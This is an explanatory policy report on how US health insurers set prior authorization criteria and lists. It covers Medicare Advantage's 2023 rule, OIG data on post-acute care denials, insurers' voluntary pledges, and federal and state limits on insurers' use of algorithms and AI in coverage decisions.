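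The Senate subcommittee took from this study its figure that 13% of denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Among denied payment requests, the share was 18%. Insurers denied some of these requests because they applied conditions Medicare does not have, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. In other cases, insurers said the records were insufficient, but OIG's reviewers found enough in them to approve the care. Some denials were mistakes by staff or software. Insurers often reversed denials after the patient or provider disputed them.

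AHIP, the insurers' national association, objected that the sample was too small to support OIG's conclusions, according to National Law Review. A simple random sample of 250 has a margin of error of about four percentage points around a result of 13%, so sampling error alone would not explain the result. The study's age and its reliance on a single week are better reasons for caution. HHS OIG (2022) recommended that CMS issue new guidance on insurers' criteria and examine those criteria in its audits, and CMS agreed.

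### What the 2023 rule allows

CMS set the new limits in an April 2023 rule, and they have applied to coverage since January 1, 2024. The current text is in eCFR's *Subpart C—Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*. A Medicare Advantage insurer must follow national coverage determinations, local coverage determinations for its area, and the general conditions in traditional Medicare's laws. It may not deny a basic Medicare benefit based on a criterion the rule does not allow.

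The insurer may write internal coverage criteria only where Medicare's own criteria are "not fully established". The regulation recognizes three such situations:

- Medicare's general provisions need additional criteria before anyone can apply them consistently. The insurer must demonstrate that its additions have clinical benefits "highly likely to outweigh any clinical harms", including harm from delayed care.
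- A national or local determination explicitly allows coverage beyond the uses it lists.
- No Medicare statute, regulation or determination sets criteria for the service.

In all three cases, the insurer must base its criteria on widely used treatment guidelines from specialty organizations or on strong published research, such as large randomized trials. It must also publish the criteria, a summary of the evidence, a list of sources and its reasoning. The regulation makes no exception for licensed products, so an insurer that uses MCG or InterQual to fill a gap must meet the same requirements.

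In February 2024, CMS closed some possible loopholes in its answers to insurers' questions. Dobson (2024), a lawyer writing in a compliance journal, explains that an insurer that borrows a local determination from another region must justify and publish the criteria as if it had written them. Insurers also cannot use an algorithm to apply internal criteria that they have not made public.

The back-pain patient's insurer could probably defend its six-week condition under the first of the three situations. Medicare's "reasonable and necessary" standard is a general provision, and doctors could disagree about what it means for an MRI. The American Academy of Family Physicians advises against imaging for low back pain in the first six weeks unless there are warning signs, because most such pain improves without it. The insurer would have much less support for a twelve-week condition.

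The insurer judges for itself, at least initially, whether it has met the test. If it wants to apply one region's local determinations to all its patients in a local plan, it must notify CMS, which reviews the choice and can reject it. The regulation requires no such notice or review for internal criteria, so an unsupported criterion can stay in use until someone challenges it in an audit or appeal.

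### Rehabilitation hospital or nursing facility?

A doctor may want to send a 78-year-old man in a Medicare Advantage plan to a rehabilitation hospital (formally an inpatient rehabilitation facility) after a stroke, for intensive therapy under close medical supervision. The insurer may think a skilled nursing facility would be enough. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $24,000 for a rehabilitation hospital stay in 2023 and $16,000 for a skilled nursing facility stay, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

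Medicare has detailed conditions for this admission, and the 2023 rule names them among those insurers must follow. There must be a reasonable expectation on admission that the patient:

- needs at least two kinds of therapy, including physical or occupational therapy;
- can take part in and benefit from an intensive program, generally three hours a day on five days a week;
- is stable enough to participate;
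- needs supervision by a rehabilitation physician.

To qualify for a skilled nursing facility, a patient must need daily skilled nursing or therapy that, as a practical matter, he can get only as an inpatient there. He could also meet the conditions for a rehabilitation hospital. When CMS issued the rule, it explained that an insurer may refuse the setting a doctor orders only if the patient doesn't meet the criteria for that setting. The insurer therefore cannot deny the rehabilitation hospital just because a nursing facility would also help him.

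The rehabilitation hospital would argue that these criteria are "fully established" because Medicare has specified the therapy, the hours and the supervision. The insurer could reply that Medicare has not specified how to tell whether an exhausted 78-year-old will manage three hours of therapy a day. It might want to add a minimum score on a test of movement and memory, so that its reviewers treat similar patients alike. The regulation partly supports this reply, because it allows additions that "interpret or supplement general provisions" and lists the rehabilitation conditions under the heading of general coverage conditions. But the insurer would have to show that a cutoff score was highly likely to do more good than harm, which would be difficult if some patients who scored below it recovered well in rehabilitation hospitals.

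The insurer may not need a cutoff, because its doctor can read the records, predict that the man will tolerate only one hour a day, and deny the request under Medicare's own conditions. The 2023 rule limits what an insurer can add to those conditions, but a reviewer can still apply them strictly. A wrong prediction is hard to prove, because a patient who goes to a nursing facility never gets to attempt three hours.

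OIG's figures suggest that insurers do apply the conditions differently. In HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, issued in June 2026, the inspectors compared 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024, when the new rule had been in force for five months. MedCity News (2026) gives the denial rates:

| Insurer | Rehabilitation hospital requests denied | Long-term care hospital requests denied |
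|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth Group | 66% | 71% |
| Humana | 54% | 72% |
| CVS Health | 51% | 80% |
| The other 16 insurers together | 41% | 42% |

Patients appealed only 31% of rehabilitation hospital denials. Insurers reversed 43% of the denials that were appealed, or about 13% of all denials. The reversal rate on appeal ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. The contractor naviHealth denied 68% of the rehabilitation hospital requests it handled, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

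Some of the variation may come from differences among patients, or from hospitals that request intensive rehabilitation too readily. OIG did not judge whether individual denials were right, but it wrote that very high or low rates may reflect differences in how insurers "interpret or apply coverage criteria" (quoted in TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*). It plans to review a sample of case files, which should show more than the rates can. The 2024 data do show that insurers subject to the same written conditions had different denial rates, though an advocacy group for Medicare Advantage has called the data outdated, and insurers may have changed since.

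Insurers denied a much smaller share of requests for skilled nursing facilities: 12% overall, with a range from 0.4% to 23%, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The gap between 12% and 54% could be explained by insurers steering patients to the cheaper setting, or by doctors often requesting the more expensive setting for patients who did not qualify.

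The appeal results more strongly suggest that reviewers misapplied Medicare's conditions. Insurers reversed 95% of the nursing facility denials that patients or their providers appealed, and 97% of those that naviHealth had issued. If the original reviewers had applied the conditions correctly, insurers should have reversed few of these denials, except where new evidence arrived. KFF suggests that insurers may also reverse denials they believe were correct, because losing at the next stage, an independent review, harms their quality ratings.

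OIG also found that insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. Medicare's test is whether the patient needs skilled care every day. An insurer that treated living in a nursing home as a reason to refuse would be adding a condition, even if it never wrote it down. OIG asked CMS to find out why the rates differ.

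### Changes for 2026 and 2027, and what auditors found

In its proposals for 2026, CMS tried to tighten the 2023 rule by clarifying the definition of internal coverage criteria and making sure insurers applied them properly and made them public. The final rule of April 2025 contained none of this, according to the Society of Gynecologic Oncology's *MA Part D Plan Year 2026 final rule summary* (2025). CMS (2025) said it might return to some of the provisions it had left out.

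The missing definition also affects audits. Commenters on CMS's draft audit documents asked for a definition that would apply across the industry. CMS agreed in its *Response to comments (60-day)* that one would help but said the audit documents were the wrong place for it. It deleted its draft definition and referred commenters to the 2026 proposal, which it then did not complete. An insurer can therefore still argue that a detailed checklist explains Medicare's rules without adding to them. If that argument succeeds, the insurer does not have to justify or publish the checklist.

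CMS did adopt a related protection for 2026, which bars insurers from reversing their approval of a hospital admission unless there is fraud or a clear administrative error, according to *CMS posts Medicare Advantage final rule* in Becker's ASC Review. This makes an approval more dependable but does not change the criteria for granting one.

Each Medicare Advantage insurer has a committee that must review its prior authorization policies every year and check that they are consistent with traditional Medicare. CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) removes the requirements that this committee include a health equity expert and publish a yearly health equity analysis. The fact sheet mentions no change to internal coverage criteria, and the 2023 wording was still in force in July 2026.

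CMS auditors select up to 20 services and check whether the insurer's criteria are stricter than traditional Medicare's. The insurer must list each criterion separately and state which of the three situations permits it. If the insurer says it is interpreting a Medicare rule, it must quote the rule word for word, so it would have to connect the six-week condition, for example, to specific Medicare language.

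CMS's *2024 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* describes 39 audits of companies that covered 87.6% of people in Medicare Advantage. CMS concluded that insurers "generally adhered" to national and local coverage determinations and used internal criteria to make consistent decisions. However, auditors found some reviewers who had overlooked clinical information that supported approval. CMS warned readers not to draw conclusions about insurers' performance, because this was the first year of the requirements.

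CMS fined seven companies after the 2024 audits. The fines ranged from $5,800 to $285,476 and totaled about $435,000. They covered many kinds of violations, and the report does not link them to unlawful criteria. Even the largest fine equals the cost of about a dozen stays in a rehabilitation hospital.

Providers were less satisfied. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofits that care for older people, took the same report as evidence that insurers' internal failures were still delaying care. Becker's Hospital Review's *Unnecessary Medicare Advantage denials harming Louisiana patients*, written from the providers' side, says doctors and hospitals saw little improvement after the rule took effect. Providers earn money from the care in dispute, so their impressions are weaker evidence than a review of case files would be.

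CMS conducted fewer audits in 2025 because of a contract dispute. Its *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* found that decisions by insurers' contractors "were not always consistent with Medicare coverage requirements", but did not give a number. OIG's concern about naviHealth was similar. The insurer remains responsible for a contractor's decisions, but it can publish lawful criteria and still fail to notice that the contractor applies them badly.

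### Medicaid, marketplace and employer plans

Other types of private coverage have no rule like Medicare Advantage's, because most of these plans have no equivalent of traditional Medicare to match. The contract's definition of medical necessity therefore matters more.

| Coverage | Main limit on the insurer's criteria | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Traditional Medicare's rules; internal criteria only in gaps, with evidence and publication | How to apply general conditions to one patient |
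| Medicaid managed care | A definition of medical necessity no more restrictive than the state program's | Detailed criteria, within the state's definition and contract |
| Marketplace plans | Required categories of benefits, bans on discriminatory design, and state law | The definition and the criteria, where state law is silent |
| Self-funded employer plans | The plan's own terms, and federal laws on fair review and mental health | Most of the definition and the criteria |

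Medicaid's rules are the closest to Medicare Advantage's, since a managed care plan's criteria are compared with those of the state's own program. Federal regulations also require the plan to adopt practice guidelines based on sound clinical evidence or the consensus of providers in the field. For patients under 21, Medicaid must cover treatment needed to "correct or ameliorate" a health condition, which can override a stricter limit for adults. But each state defines medical necessity for its own program, so a plan's freedom to choose criteria varies by state.

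The Affordable Care Act specifies categories of care that marketplace plans must cover, such as hospital treatment and rehabilitation, but does not define when an individual patient needs that care. States can set those standards. California, for example, requires insurers to judge mental health and addiction treatment by criteria from nonprofit professional associations, so insurers cannot substitute stricter criteria of their own.

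Such state laws generally do not reach self-funded plans. These plans' documents often give the administrator discretion to interpret them, and federal courts then usually uphold a denial unless it was unreasonable. Showing that another criterion would have been better is not enough. However, ERISA's regulations let the patient obtain the criterion behind a denial free of charge, and federal parity law forbids plans from restricting mental health care more tightly than comparable medical care.

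*Wit v. United Behavioral Health* shows how much the contract can matter. In 2019 a federal judge in California found that the company, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, had used guidelines for mental health and addiction treatment that were stricter than generally accepted standards of care. He later ordered it to reconsider about 67,000 claims. In 2023 an appeals court overturned much of the decision, partly because the plans excluded care that fell short of accepted standards but did not promise to cover all care that met them. A Medicare Advantage insurer with similarly strict guidelines would have had to justify them under the 2023 rule, whatever its contract said.

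Private accreditors also put some pressure on insurers. NCQA, which accredits health plans, checks that an organization makes its criteria available electronically, through an EHR, portal or website, according to NCQA's *Corrections, Clarifications and Policy Changes to the 2026 UM Accreditation Standards* (2025). Doctors can then see what the insurer will ask for, even where no law makes the insurer justify it.

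### The case for insurers' own criteria

Insurers argue mainly that written criteria make decisions consistent. Without them, approval would depend on which reviewer received the request, as it did when Humana's reviewers disagreed about the same patient. An insurer can also revise its policy within months of an important trial, while Medicare may take years to issue a determination or never issue one.

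UnitedHealth has offered evidence that it writes its policies carefully. In *A message from our CEO*, Hemsley reported in November 2026 that two outside firms had reviewed how UnitedHealthcare develops its medical policies. The firms examined nine policies and found that research supported all of them, but recommended making the policies clearer and more consistent. More than 80 people at the company work on its medical policies, including physicians and epidemiologists.

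UnitedHealth paid for the review, which covered only nine policies. The larger limitation is that the firms did not evaluate how the company applies its policies to patients, as Parduhn (2026) points out in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*. OIG's findings concern how policies are applied. A policy on rehabilitation hospitals could cite excellent research while a contractor's reviewers consistently underestimated how much therapy patients could tolerate.

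Written criteria help reviewers treat similar patients alike, but a lenient criterion does this as well as a strict one. Consistency is therefore no reason to choose six weeks over four, and the insurer needs clinical evidence for that choice. Where the evidence is thin, the insurer has a financial reason to prefer the stricter number. Publishing the criteria helps because specialists can check the citations and object.

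Frequent revisions also burden doctors, who have to keep up with each insurer's changes. Parduhn (2026) reports in *UnitedHealthcare pledges fewer coverage changes, faster doctor payments in 2027* that UnitedHealthcare voluntarily promised in December 2026 to make fewer coverage changes in 2027.

### When a criterion becomes code

Software applies a criterion faster than a nurse can and the same way every time, which is an advantage when the criterion is good. But it also removes the small exceptions that experienced reviewers make. If a patient completed five and a half weeks of therapy before her therapist fell ill, a nurse may approve the request, but a program that requires six weeks will not approve it unless someone has written in that exception. If the evidence for the six-week requirement is weak, the program still applies it to every patient.

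Programming can also change the criterion. The family physicians' advice concerns the first six weeks of back pain. The insurer's policy requires six weeks of conservative treatment, which is stricter because people rarely start treatment the day the pain begins. The sample code for the insurer's questionnaire is stricter still, because it counts only coded physical therapy visits. A woman who has had pain for two months and has exercised at home for seven weeks satisfies the advice and the policy but not the code. If a later program treats her blank answer as a failure, it applies a condition that no specialty society recommended and the insurer never published.

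Errors in code spread in the same way, because one faulty line can affect every similar request until someone notices. CMS's 2024 audits found that insurers had issued denials "due to a system logic error", and in 2025 auditors found a prior authorization system that mishandled appeals after an update. But a faulty line is easier to correct than the habits of many reviewers, because the insurer can fix it once and use its records to find the patients affected.

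Medicare Advantage insurers may not use unpublished criteria in their algorithms. That ban should apply to a program that accepts only coded therapy visits when the published policy accepts any conservative treatment. An auditor who reads only the policy could miss the problem. Under its audit protocol, CMS can ask an insurer for its tools as well as its guidelines, so an auditor could compare the two.

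## How free are insurers to choose which services need approval and what proof to ask for?

An insurer applies its clinical criteria only to the services on its prior authorization list. If lumbar MRIs are not on the list, the back-pain patient can get her scan without the insurer checking how many weeks of therapy she has had. The 2024 rule makes covered insurers publish their lists but does not address how they choose the services on them, as KFF's *Final Prior Authorization Rules Look to Streamline the Process, but Issues Remain* points out.

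Insurers also decide which documents to require, what to do when one is missing, whether to take extra time, and which doctors to exempt. Most limits on these choices come from other regulations, and Medicare Advantage plans face the most.

### Which services are on the list

Plans may not require prior authorization in an emergency. For other care, most Medicare Advantage plans may use it only to confirm a diagnosis or other medical criteria, or to make sure the care is medically necessary. This rule limits the reasons for a review more than the number of services that can require one, because an insurer can say it wants to check the medical necessity of almost any service.

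Medicare Advantage patients have more protection once treatment has begun. If a patient changes plans partway through a course of treatment, the new plan must wait at least 90 days before requiring prior authorization for it. A plan's approval for a course of treatment must last as long as the treatment is medically necessary.

An insurer can also decide how many approvals one treatment needs. Commenters asked CMS to explore a single approval for everything involved in a treatment such as a knee replacement, but the 2024 rule does not require one, so insurers can still ask for separate requests. Aetna now offers a single approval for hip and knee replacements, according to *Reducing Scope of Claims Subject to Prior Authorization* (2026), a fact sheet from AHIP, the insurers' association. One request covers X-rays, certain medications, equipment and, where appropriate, the hospital admission.

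### Which documents, and what happens if one is missing

The Prior Authorization API must identify all the documents an insurer requires for approval. The 2024 rule does not limit their number or require the insurer to show that it needs them. One commenter wanted fines for insurers with a pattern of unnecessary document requests, but CMS did not create any.

In Medicare Advantage, the limits on insurers' internal coverage criteria may restrict some demands for proof. For example, an insurer that requires an X-ray report before approving an MRI has in effect made the X-ray a condition of coverage, which it would have to justify. But if it asks for the physical therapist's own notes instead of the doctor's summary, it can argue that it only wants better proof that the patient meets an existing condition of coverage.

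If the back-pain patient's doctor forgets to attach the therapist's notes, the insurer can either deny the request or put it on hold and ask for the notes. CMS says a denial may result from incomplete or inaccurate documentation as well as from a judgment that the care is unnecessary. A denial must state its reason, so the doctor would learn of the missing notes either way.

An insurer that denies incomplete requests will publish a higher denial rate than one that receives the same requests but keeps them pending and calls the doctor's office, even if both eventually approve the same patients. Some commenters feared that shorter deadlines would lead to more denials of incomplete requests. CMS expects fewer once doctors can see the requirements in advance and send complete requests.

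### When an insurer can take longer

The conditions for a 14-day extension depend on the program. A Medicaid managed care plan can take one if it justifies its need for more information and explains how the delay serves the patient's interest. A Medicare Advantage plan can take one to get more evidence only if the evidence must come from a provider outside its network, according to DoseSpot, which sells electronic prescribing software. The plan can also extend if the patient asks or in unusual circumstances. Missing paperwork from a network doctor could therefore justify an extension in Medicaid but normally not in Medicare Advantage.

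Medicare Advantage and Medicaid managed care plans may also add up to 14 days to the 72-hour limit for expedited requests, so a patient with an urgent need could wait 17 days. Medicare Advantage insurers have less control over which requests count as urgent, because they must expedite any request that a doctor states meets the standard for urgency. When only the patient asks for a faster decision, the insurer decides whether the request meets that standard.

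Several commenters wanted a missed deadline to count as an approval, but CMS rejected this as impractical. In Medicare Advantage and in Medicaid and CHIP managed care, a missed deadline generally counts as a denial, so the patient can appeal without waiting for an answer.

The public cannot tell how often insurers extend their review time. Insurers must publish the percentage of requests that they approved after an extension, but not the percentage that they denied after one.

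### Which doctors are exempt

A "gold card" exempts a doctor from some prior authorization requirements because the insurer has approved nearly all of the doctor's past requests. CMS asked for comments on gold cards, including whether to count them in the Star Ratings that measure the quality of Medicare Advantage plans, but adopted no policy. Under the 2024 rule, an insurer can therefore design its own program, change it or choose not to have one.

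Programs with the same name can differ considerably. UnitedHealthcare's program covers 514 billing codes and has cut requests from eligible medical groups by an average of 30%, according to AHIP. Highmark, a Blue Cross Blue Shield insurer, has 25,000 "trusted" clinicians, who must still send the insurer a short notice with the procedure and diagnosis codes.

Some states require insurers to exempt certain doctors from prior authorization. The Texas Medical Association's *Prior Auth Processes to Streamline Under Medicare Advantage, Other Federal Programs* describes a 2021 Texas law, since copied by other states, that exempts doctors for a particular service if the insurer approved at least 90% of their recent requests for it. These exemptions, known as gold cards, do little for a doctor who orders a service too rarely to build a record. They can also leave out a good doctor with many unusual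 patients, because an approval rate measures how often requests meet the insurer's criteria.

Gold cards also make denial rates harder to compare, as KFF notes. Suppose an insurer denies 5% of 600 requests from one group of doctors and 20% of 400 requests from another. It denies 30 requests from the first group and 80 from the second, or 11% of the total. If it exempts the first group, it denies 80 of the remaining 400 requests. Its published denial rate rises to 20%, even though it denies 30 fewer requests.

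### One heart scan, two insurers

For 2026, EmblemHealth removed echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart, from its list of services that need prior authorization. A cardiologist who wants one for an EmblemHealth patient with shortness of breath can do it during the same visit if the cardiologist has the equipment.

Independence Blue Cross waives approval for echocardiograms and some other imaging, but only for selected health systems with a record of ordering tests in line with guidelines. A patient it insures can have an echocardiogram without waiting for approval if his cardiologist works in one of those systems. Otherwise, the cardiologist's office must send a request with whatever records the insurer requires. In a Medicare Advantage plan, the patient could then wait up to seven days for an answer, or longer with an extension.

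Both insurers can comply fully with the 2024 rule, which does not require either to treat echocardiograms as the other does.

### What insurers promised in 2025

In June 2025, dozens of insurers made six voluntary promises about prior authorization, with the support of HHS and CMS. By August 2026, participating plans covered 270 million Americans, according to an AHIP executive interviewed by the managed care journal AJMC (2026). *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), a presentation to state regulators by AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), gives the wording of each promise.

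| Promise | Due | What outsiders could measure | Results reported by the trade groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require fewer prior authorizations | January 2026 | Changes in published lists and in the number of requests | An estimated 11% reduction |
| Honor a previous insurer's approval for 90 days when a patient changes plans during treatment | January 2026 | The share of such approvals that the new insurer honors | Participating plans are doing this; no count |
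| Explain denials clearly and provide staff to help patients | January 2026 | Whether letters include the next steps; clarity is harder to measure | Clearer letters; no count |
| Have a clinician review denials based on medical necessity | Already in effect | Who reviewed a denial, but not how carefully | Described as existing practice |
| Answer at least 80% of approvals in real time | 2027 | Response times | No figure in the April 2026 update |
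| Develop common electronic requests | 2027 | Whether insurers' systems accept the same data | Not yet due |

The first promise sets no minimum, so an insurer could keep it by dropping the approval requirement for one rarely used service. The National Health Law Program, which advocates for low-income patients, objects in *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* that insurers set their own goals and face no consequences for missing them. It also points out that some promises repeat existing legal duties, such as explaining denials.

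Sausser and Rayasam (2026), in *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process*, reported in July that some insurers had chosen not to sign an updated version of the pledge and would not carry out every promise. The largest national insurers, including UnitedHealthcare, Humana, Elevance, Cigna and CVS Health's Aetna, were still on the trade groups' list of signatories in June 2026.

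### What the 11% and 80% figures mean

The trade groups announced in April 2026 that insurers had eliminated 11% of prior authorizations, or 6.5 million. This is an estimate based on insurers' own data. Each insurer counted how many of its 2024 requests had involved billing codes it removed from its list by January 1, 2026. AHIP does not say whether insurers subtracted requests for services they had added to their lists. The estimate covers fully insured commercial plans, marketplace plans and Medicare Advantage, but not Medicaid or self-funded plans. The reduction in Medicare Advantage was more than 15%.

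The pledge may not have caused all of the reduction. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Health Plans Reduce Prior Authorization, Support Continuity of Care* describes the 11% reduction as achieved since insurers made their commitments. But the pledge lets insurers count changes made since January 2024, about a year and a half before they signed it. Humana, for example, removed more than 340 codes over 2024 and 2025.

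Reducing the number of requests also may not reduce denials by much. HealthExec's *Insurance industry boasts 11% reduction in prior authorizations since 2025 reform rollout* notes that the effect on denials is unclear. Insurers say they consider approval rates when they choose which services no longer need approval. If they had been approving 98% of the 6.5 million requests, eliminating those requests would prevent 130,000 denials. Doctors would still save the time spent preparing all 6.5 million.

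Outsiders will soon be able to check part of this claim by comparing the lists covered insurers posted in 2026 with those due in March 2027. The lists will not show how many patients need each service. Cigna says removing 345 tests, procedures and services eliminated about 521,000 requests, but another insurer could remove thousands of codes that doctors rarely use and eliminate few requests.

The 80% target also covers only approvals of requests that arrive electronically "with all necessary clinical documentation", and the insurer decides what is necessary. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests. If 600 arrive electronically, 400 of those are complete, and the insurer approves 350 of the complete ones, it could meet the target by answering 280 of those 350 in real time, which is 28% of all requests. An insurer could also make the target easier to reach by demanding more documents, because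 fewer requests would then count as complete.

### The employers' pledge

In October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and two other large employers pledged faster, electronic prior authorization, according to LaPointe. The pledge could help patients not included in the 11%, because it concerns self-funded plans. An employer with such a plan can also change the list of services that need approval.

No federal rule requires these plans to publish their lists, denial rates or response times, so the public cannot measure progress unless the companies release figures. ERISA lets employees sue for benefits due under their plan's terms, so they could enforce a promise that their employer wrote into those terms, but a public announcement alone gives them much less to rely on.

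### States that limit the list by law

Massachusetts regulators studied insurers' data and then banned prior authorization for many services, including urgent and primary care. An insurer subject to the ban cannot go back to requiring approval for those services, even if its costs rise.

Iowa gives more discretion to the companies that review requests. A 2025 law requires them to examine their lists of services needing approval every year and drop those approved so routinely that the reviews do not improve care or save enough money to justify their cost. The law doesn't specify an approval rate at which a service must be dropped, so a company that approves 95% of requests for a scan can argue that refusing the other 5% saves enough to justify the reviews.

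These state limits generally do not apply to self-funded plans, and CMS notes that federal standards override state law in Medicare Advantage, except for laws on licensing and solvency. The ban would therefore protect a Massachusetts resident with a fully insured policy, while a neighbor in Google's self-funded plan would depend on the company's pledge.

### Should insurers keep control of the list?

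Insurers say they need this freedom to focus on services where clinical risk is higher or doctors' practices vary widely. They regularly review their lists of services that need approval, and an insurer can change its list faster than a legislature can change a law. AHIP's president told the group's 2026 conference that prior authorization applies to only 7% of medical services and helps prevent wasteful spending, according to SmartBrief's *AHIP26* (2026).

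A review with a high approval rate may still be useful, because doctors may order fewer doubtful tests when they know someone will check. Independence Blue Cross reports that requests for low-value tests fell by 9% under its imaging program, even though the program exempts doctors from approval. This suggests that selective exemptions can work, but the insurer chose the participating health systems for their good records, so other doctors might respond differently. Insurers could test whether review deters doubtful orders by publishing how orders for a service changed after they stopped requiring approval for it.

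Doctors object mainly to the work and the delays. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, practices reported an average of 43 prior authorizations per physician per week, which took physicians and their staff about 12 hours, according to RealClearHealth's *Prior Authorization* (2025). Of the physicians surveyed, 87% said prior authorization increased patients' overall use of health care, and 29% said it had led to hospitalizations. The association campaigns against prior authorization, and the survey recorded doctors' impressions, some of them about drugs. The hours still matter when insurers choose which services need approval, because a practice spends time on every request, including those the insurer always approves.

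Patient advocates want limits that insurers cannot abandon. Anthony Wright of the consumer group Families USA said in Axios' *Prior authorizations fell after insurer pledges* (2026) that voluntary commitments "are not a substitute for a solution in statute". Representative Greg Murphy, a Republican and a physician, took part in the news conference announcing the insurers' pledge, but a year later he told Sausser and Rayasam that the pledge had "no teeth".

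Limiting prior authorization in Medicare Advantage has broad support in Congress, but Axios reports that the effort has repeatedly stalled over how much it would cost. That concern makes sense only if prior authorization reduces spending, though some of the savings may come from patients going without care they needed.

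## When must a human being make the decision?

Federal law has no single rule on when a person, rather than a program, must decide a prior authorization request. The requirement depends on the patient's coverage and on whether the decision is an approval or a denial.

| Coverage | Who must decide a denial based on medical necessity |
|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | A physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review it |
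| Medicaid managed care | "An individual" with appropriate expertise |
| Medicaid that the state pays for directly | No federal requirement |
| Marketplace and fully insured employer plans | A qualified clinician in some states; elsewhere, only general rules on fair review |
| Self-funded employer plans | No specific person, but the review must be "full and fair" |

These rules generally leave insurers free to let software approve a request.

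### Medicare Advantage

The 2023 rule requires Medicare Advantage insurers to base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. In February 2024 guidance quoted by Dobson, CMS said insurers may use algorithms and AI to assist with decisions. But a tool breaks the rule if it decides from a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes.

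CMS gave the example of software that predicts how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, as nH Predict does. An insurer may use the prediction but cannot end coverage on that basis alone. Before it sends notice that coverage will stop, it must reassess the patient and find that she no longer needs that level of care. If the software predicted 17 days, the insurer could reassess her on day 17 but could not stop paying just because that day had arrived.

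The guidance also forbids using AI to shift coverage criteria over time, according to *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid. For example, an insurer that kept retraining a model on its own recent denials could tighten its criteria without anyone rewriting a policy.

CMS suggested in the same guidance that insurers check a tool for bias before using it. In late 2024 it proposed regulations that included safeguards against algorithmic bias and required detailed analyses of prior authorization. It left the AI safeguards out of the final rule of April 2025, as Skilled Nursing News' *CMS Rule Fails to Put Restrictions on Medicare Advantage Plans’ AI Use* reported. CMS acknowledged "broad interest in regulation of AI" and said it might return to the subject. The abandoned safeguards mainly concerned discrimination,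 so insurers must still assess each patient and have a professional review denials. In June 2026 MACPAC wrote that neither Congress nor the administration had acted to regulate automation in prior authorization.

### Medicaid

In Medicaid managed care, a federal regulation requires "an individual who has appropriate expertise" in the patient's needs to make any decision to deny a service or approve less than the doctor requested, such as three counseling sessions instead of five. MACPAC points out that the word "individual" implies a human being, but the regulation does not expressly bar software from issuing a denial. States that pay providers directly have no equivalent federal requirement.

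MACPAC made four recommendations in June 2026:

- CMS should issue guidance that a qualified person must review and authorize every medical necessity denial or reduction in managed care, including any that software proposes.
- CMS should amend its regulations to require a qualified person to make these decisions where states pay providers directly.
- CMS should explain how states can use their existing reviews and annual reports to oversee plans' automation.
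- States should require plans, through their contracts, to disclose how they use automation.

The first two recommendations would probably change little in practice. The states and plans MACPAC interviewed said that people already review all such denials, and the Congressional Budget Office expects neither to affect federal Medicaid spending.

The other two address a larger gap in what states know. None of the people MACPAC interviewed described routine oversight of plans' automation, and some said a state might notice it only if approval or denial rates changed a lot, so a small error could go unnoticed for a long time. One patient advocate told MACPAC about finding a coding error in a state's algorithm that had led to denials for many people.

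### Employer plans and the UMR case

ERISA's "full and fair" standard covers how a plan reviews a claim. The Department of Labor's regulations require a plan to consult a health professional when a patient appeals a denial based on medical judgment, but not for the first decision.

The US Department of Labor has used the general standard to challenge bulk denials. In July 2023 it announced a suit against UMR, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary and the country's largest third-party administrator of medical claims (US Department of Labor, 2023). The department alleged that UMR had routinely denied claims for emergency care and urine drug tests in at least 2,136 self-funded plans. The case concerned bills for care that patients had already received, but the same duty of fair review applies to requests for prior authorization.

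The US Department of Labor (2023) alleged in its complaint that UMR denied emergency claims based solely on diagnosis codes, without applying the prudent-person test. Under this method, a patient who went to the hospital with chest pain could have a claim denied because the final diagnosis was heartburn. The department also alleged that UMR "applied no standard and simply denied all claims" for the drug tests. BenefitsPRO (2023) reported that, according to the suit, UMR changed this policy in 2018 after finding that appeals had overturned 98% of the denials from emergency rooms.

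The parties settled, and the court approved the deal in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit, DOL $20 Million Claim Denial Deal Gets Nod* (2025). Under the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *Consent Order and Judgment* (2025), UMR agreed to pay at least $20.25 million without admitting wrongdoing. Patients would receive $68.85 for each eligible drug test, or up to $172.12 if they could prove they had paid more. UMR also agreed to reprocess emergency claims for its current clients' plans and said it no longer used either procedure.

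UMR could charge these payments to the employers whose plans it administered, but it had to cover the administrative costs itself and pay a penalty equal to 10% of the drug-test payments. That is a weak deterrent for an administrator, since most of the money came from its clients.

The department's argument about the drug tests did not depend on whether UMR used software. An employee who denied every claim by hand, without considering medical necessity, would have violated the same duty. But the settlement set no precedent and did not resolve what ERISA requires of a tool that does evaluate each patient's records.

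### What state laws require

State laws restrict insurers' software in several ways, and many laws use more than one. These examples come from KFF, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) and *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (National Law Review, 2026).

| Type of law | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| No denial by AI alone | Iowa | AI may do the first review but cannot be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request for medical necessity |
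| Individual circumstances | Alabama | Insurers must base decisions on the patient's own history and condition, and certify each year that their AI does not rely on group data |
| Disclosure | Utah | Insurers must tell the state, providers and patients whether they use AI to review requests |
| Audit | Texas | The insurance commissioner may inspect an automated system at any time |
| Reporting | Washington | Insurers must report the percentage of prior authorization denials that AI aided |

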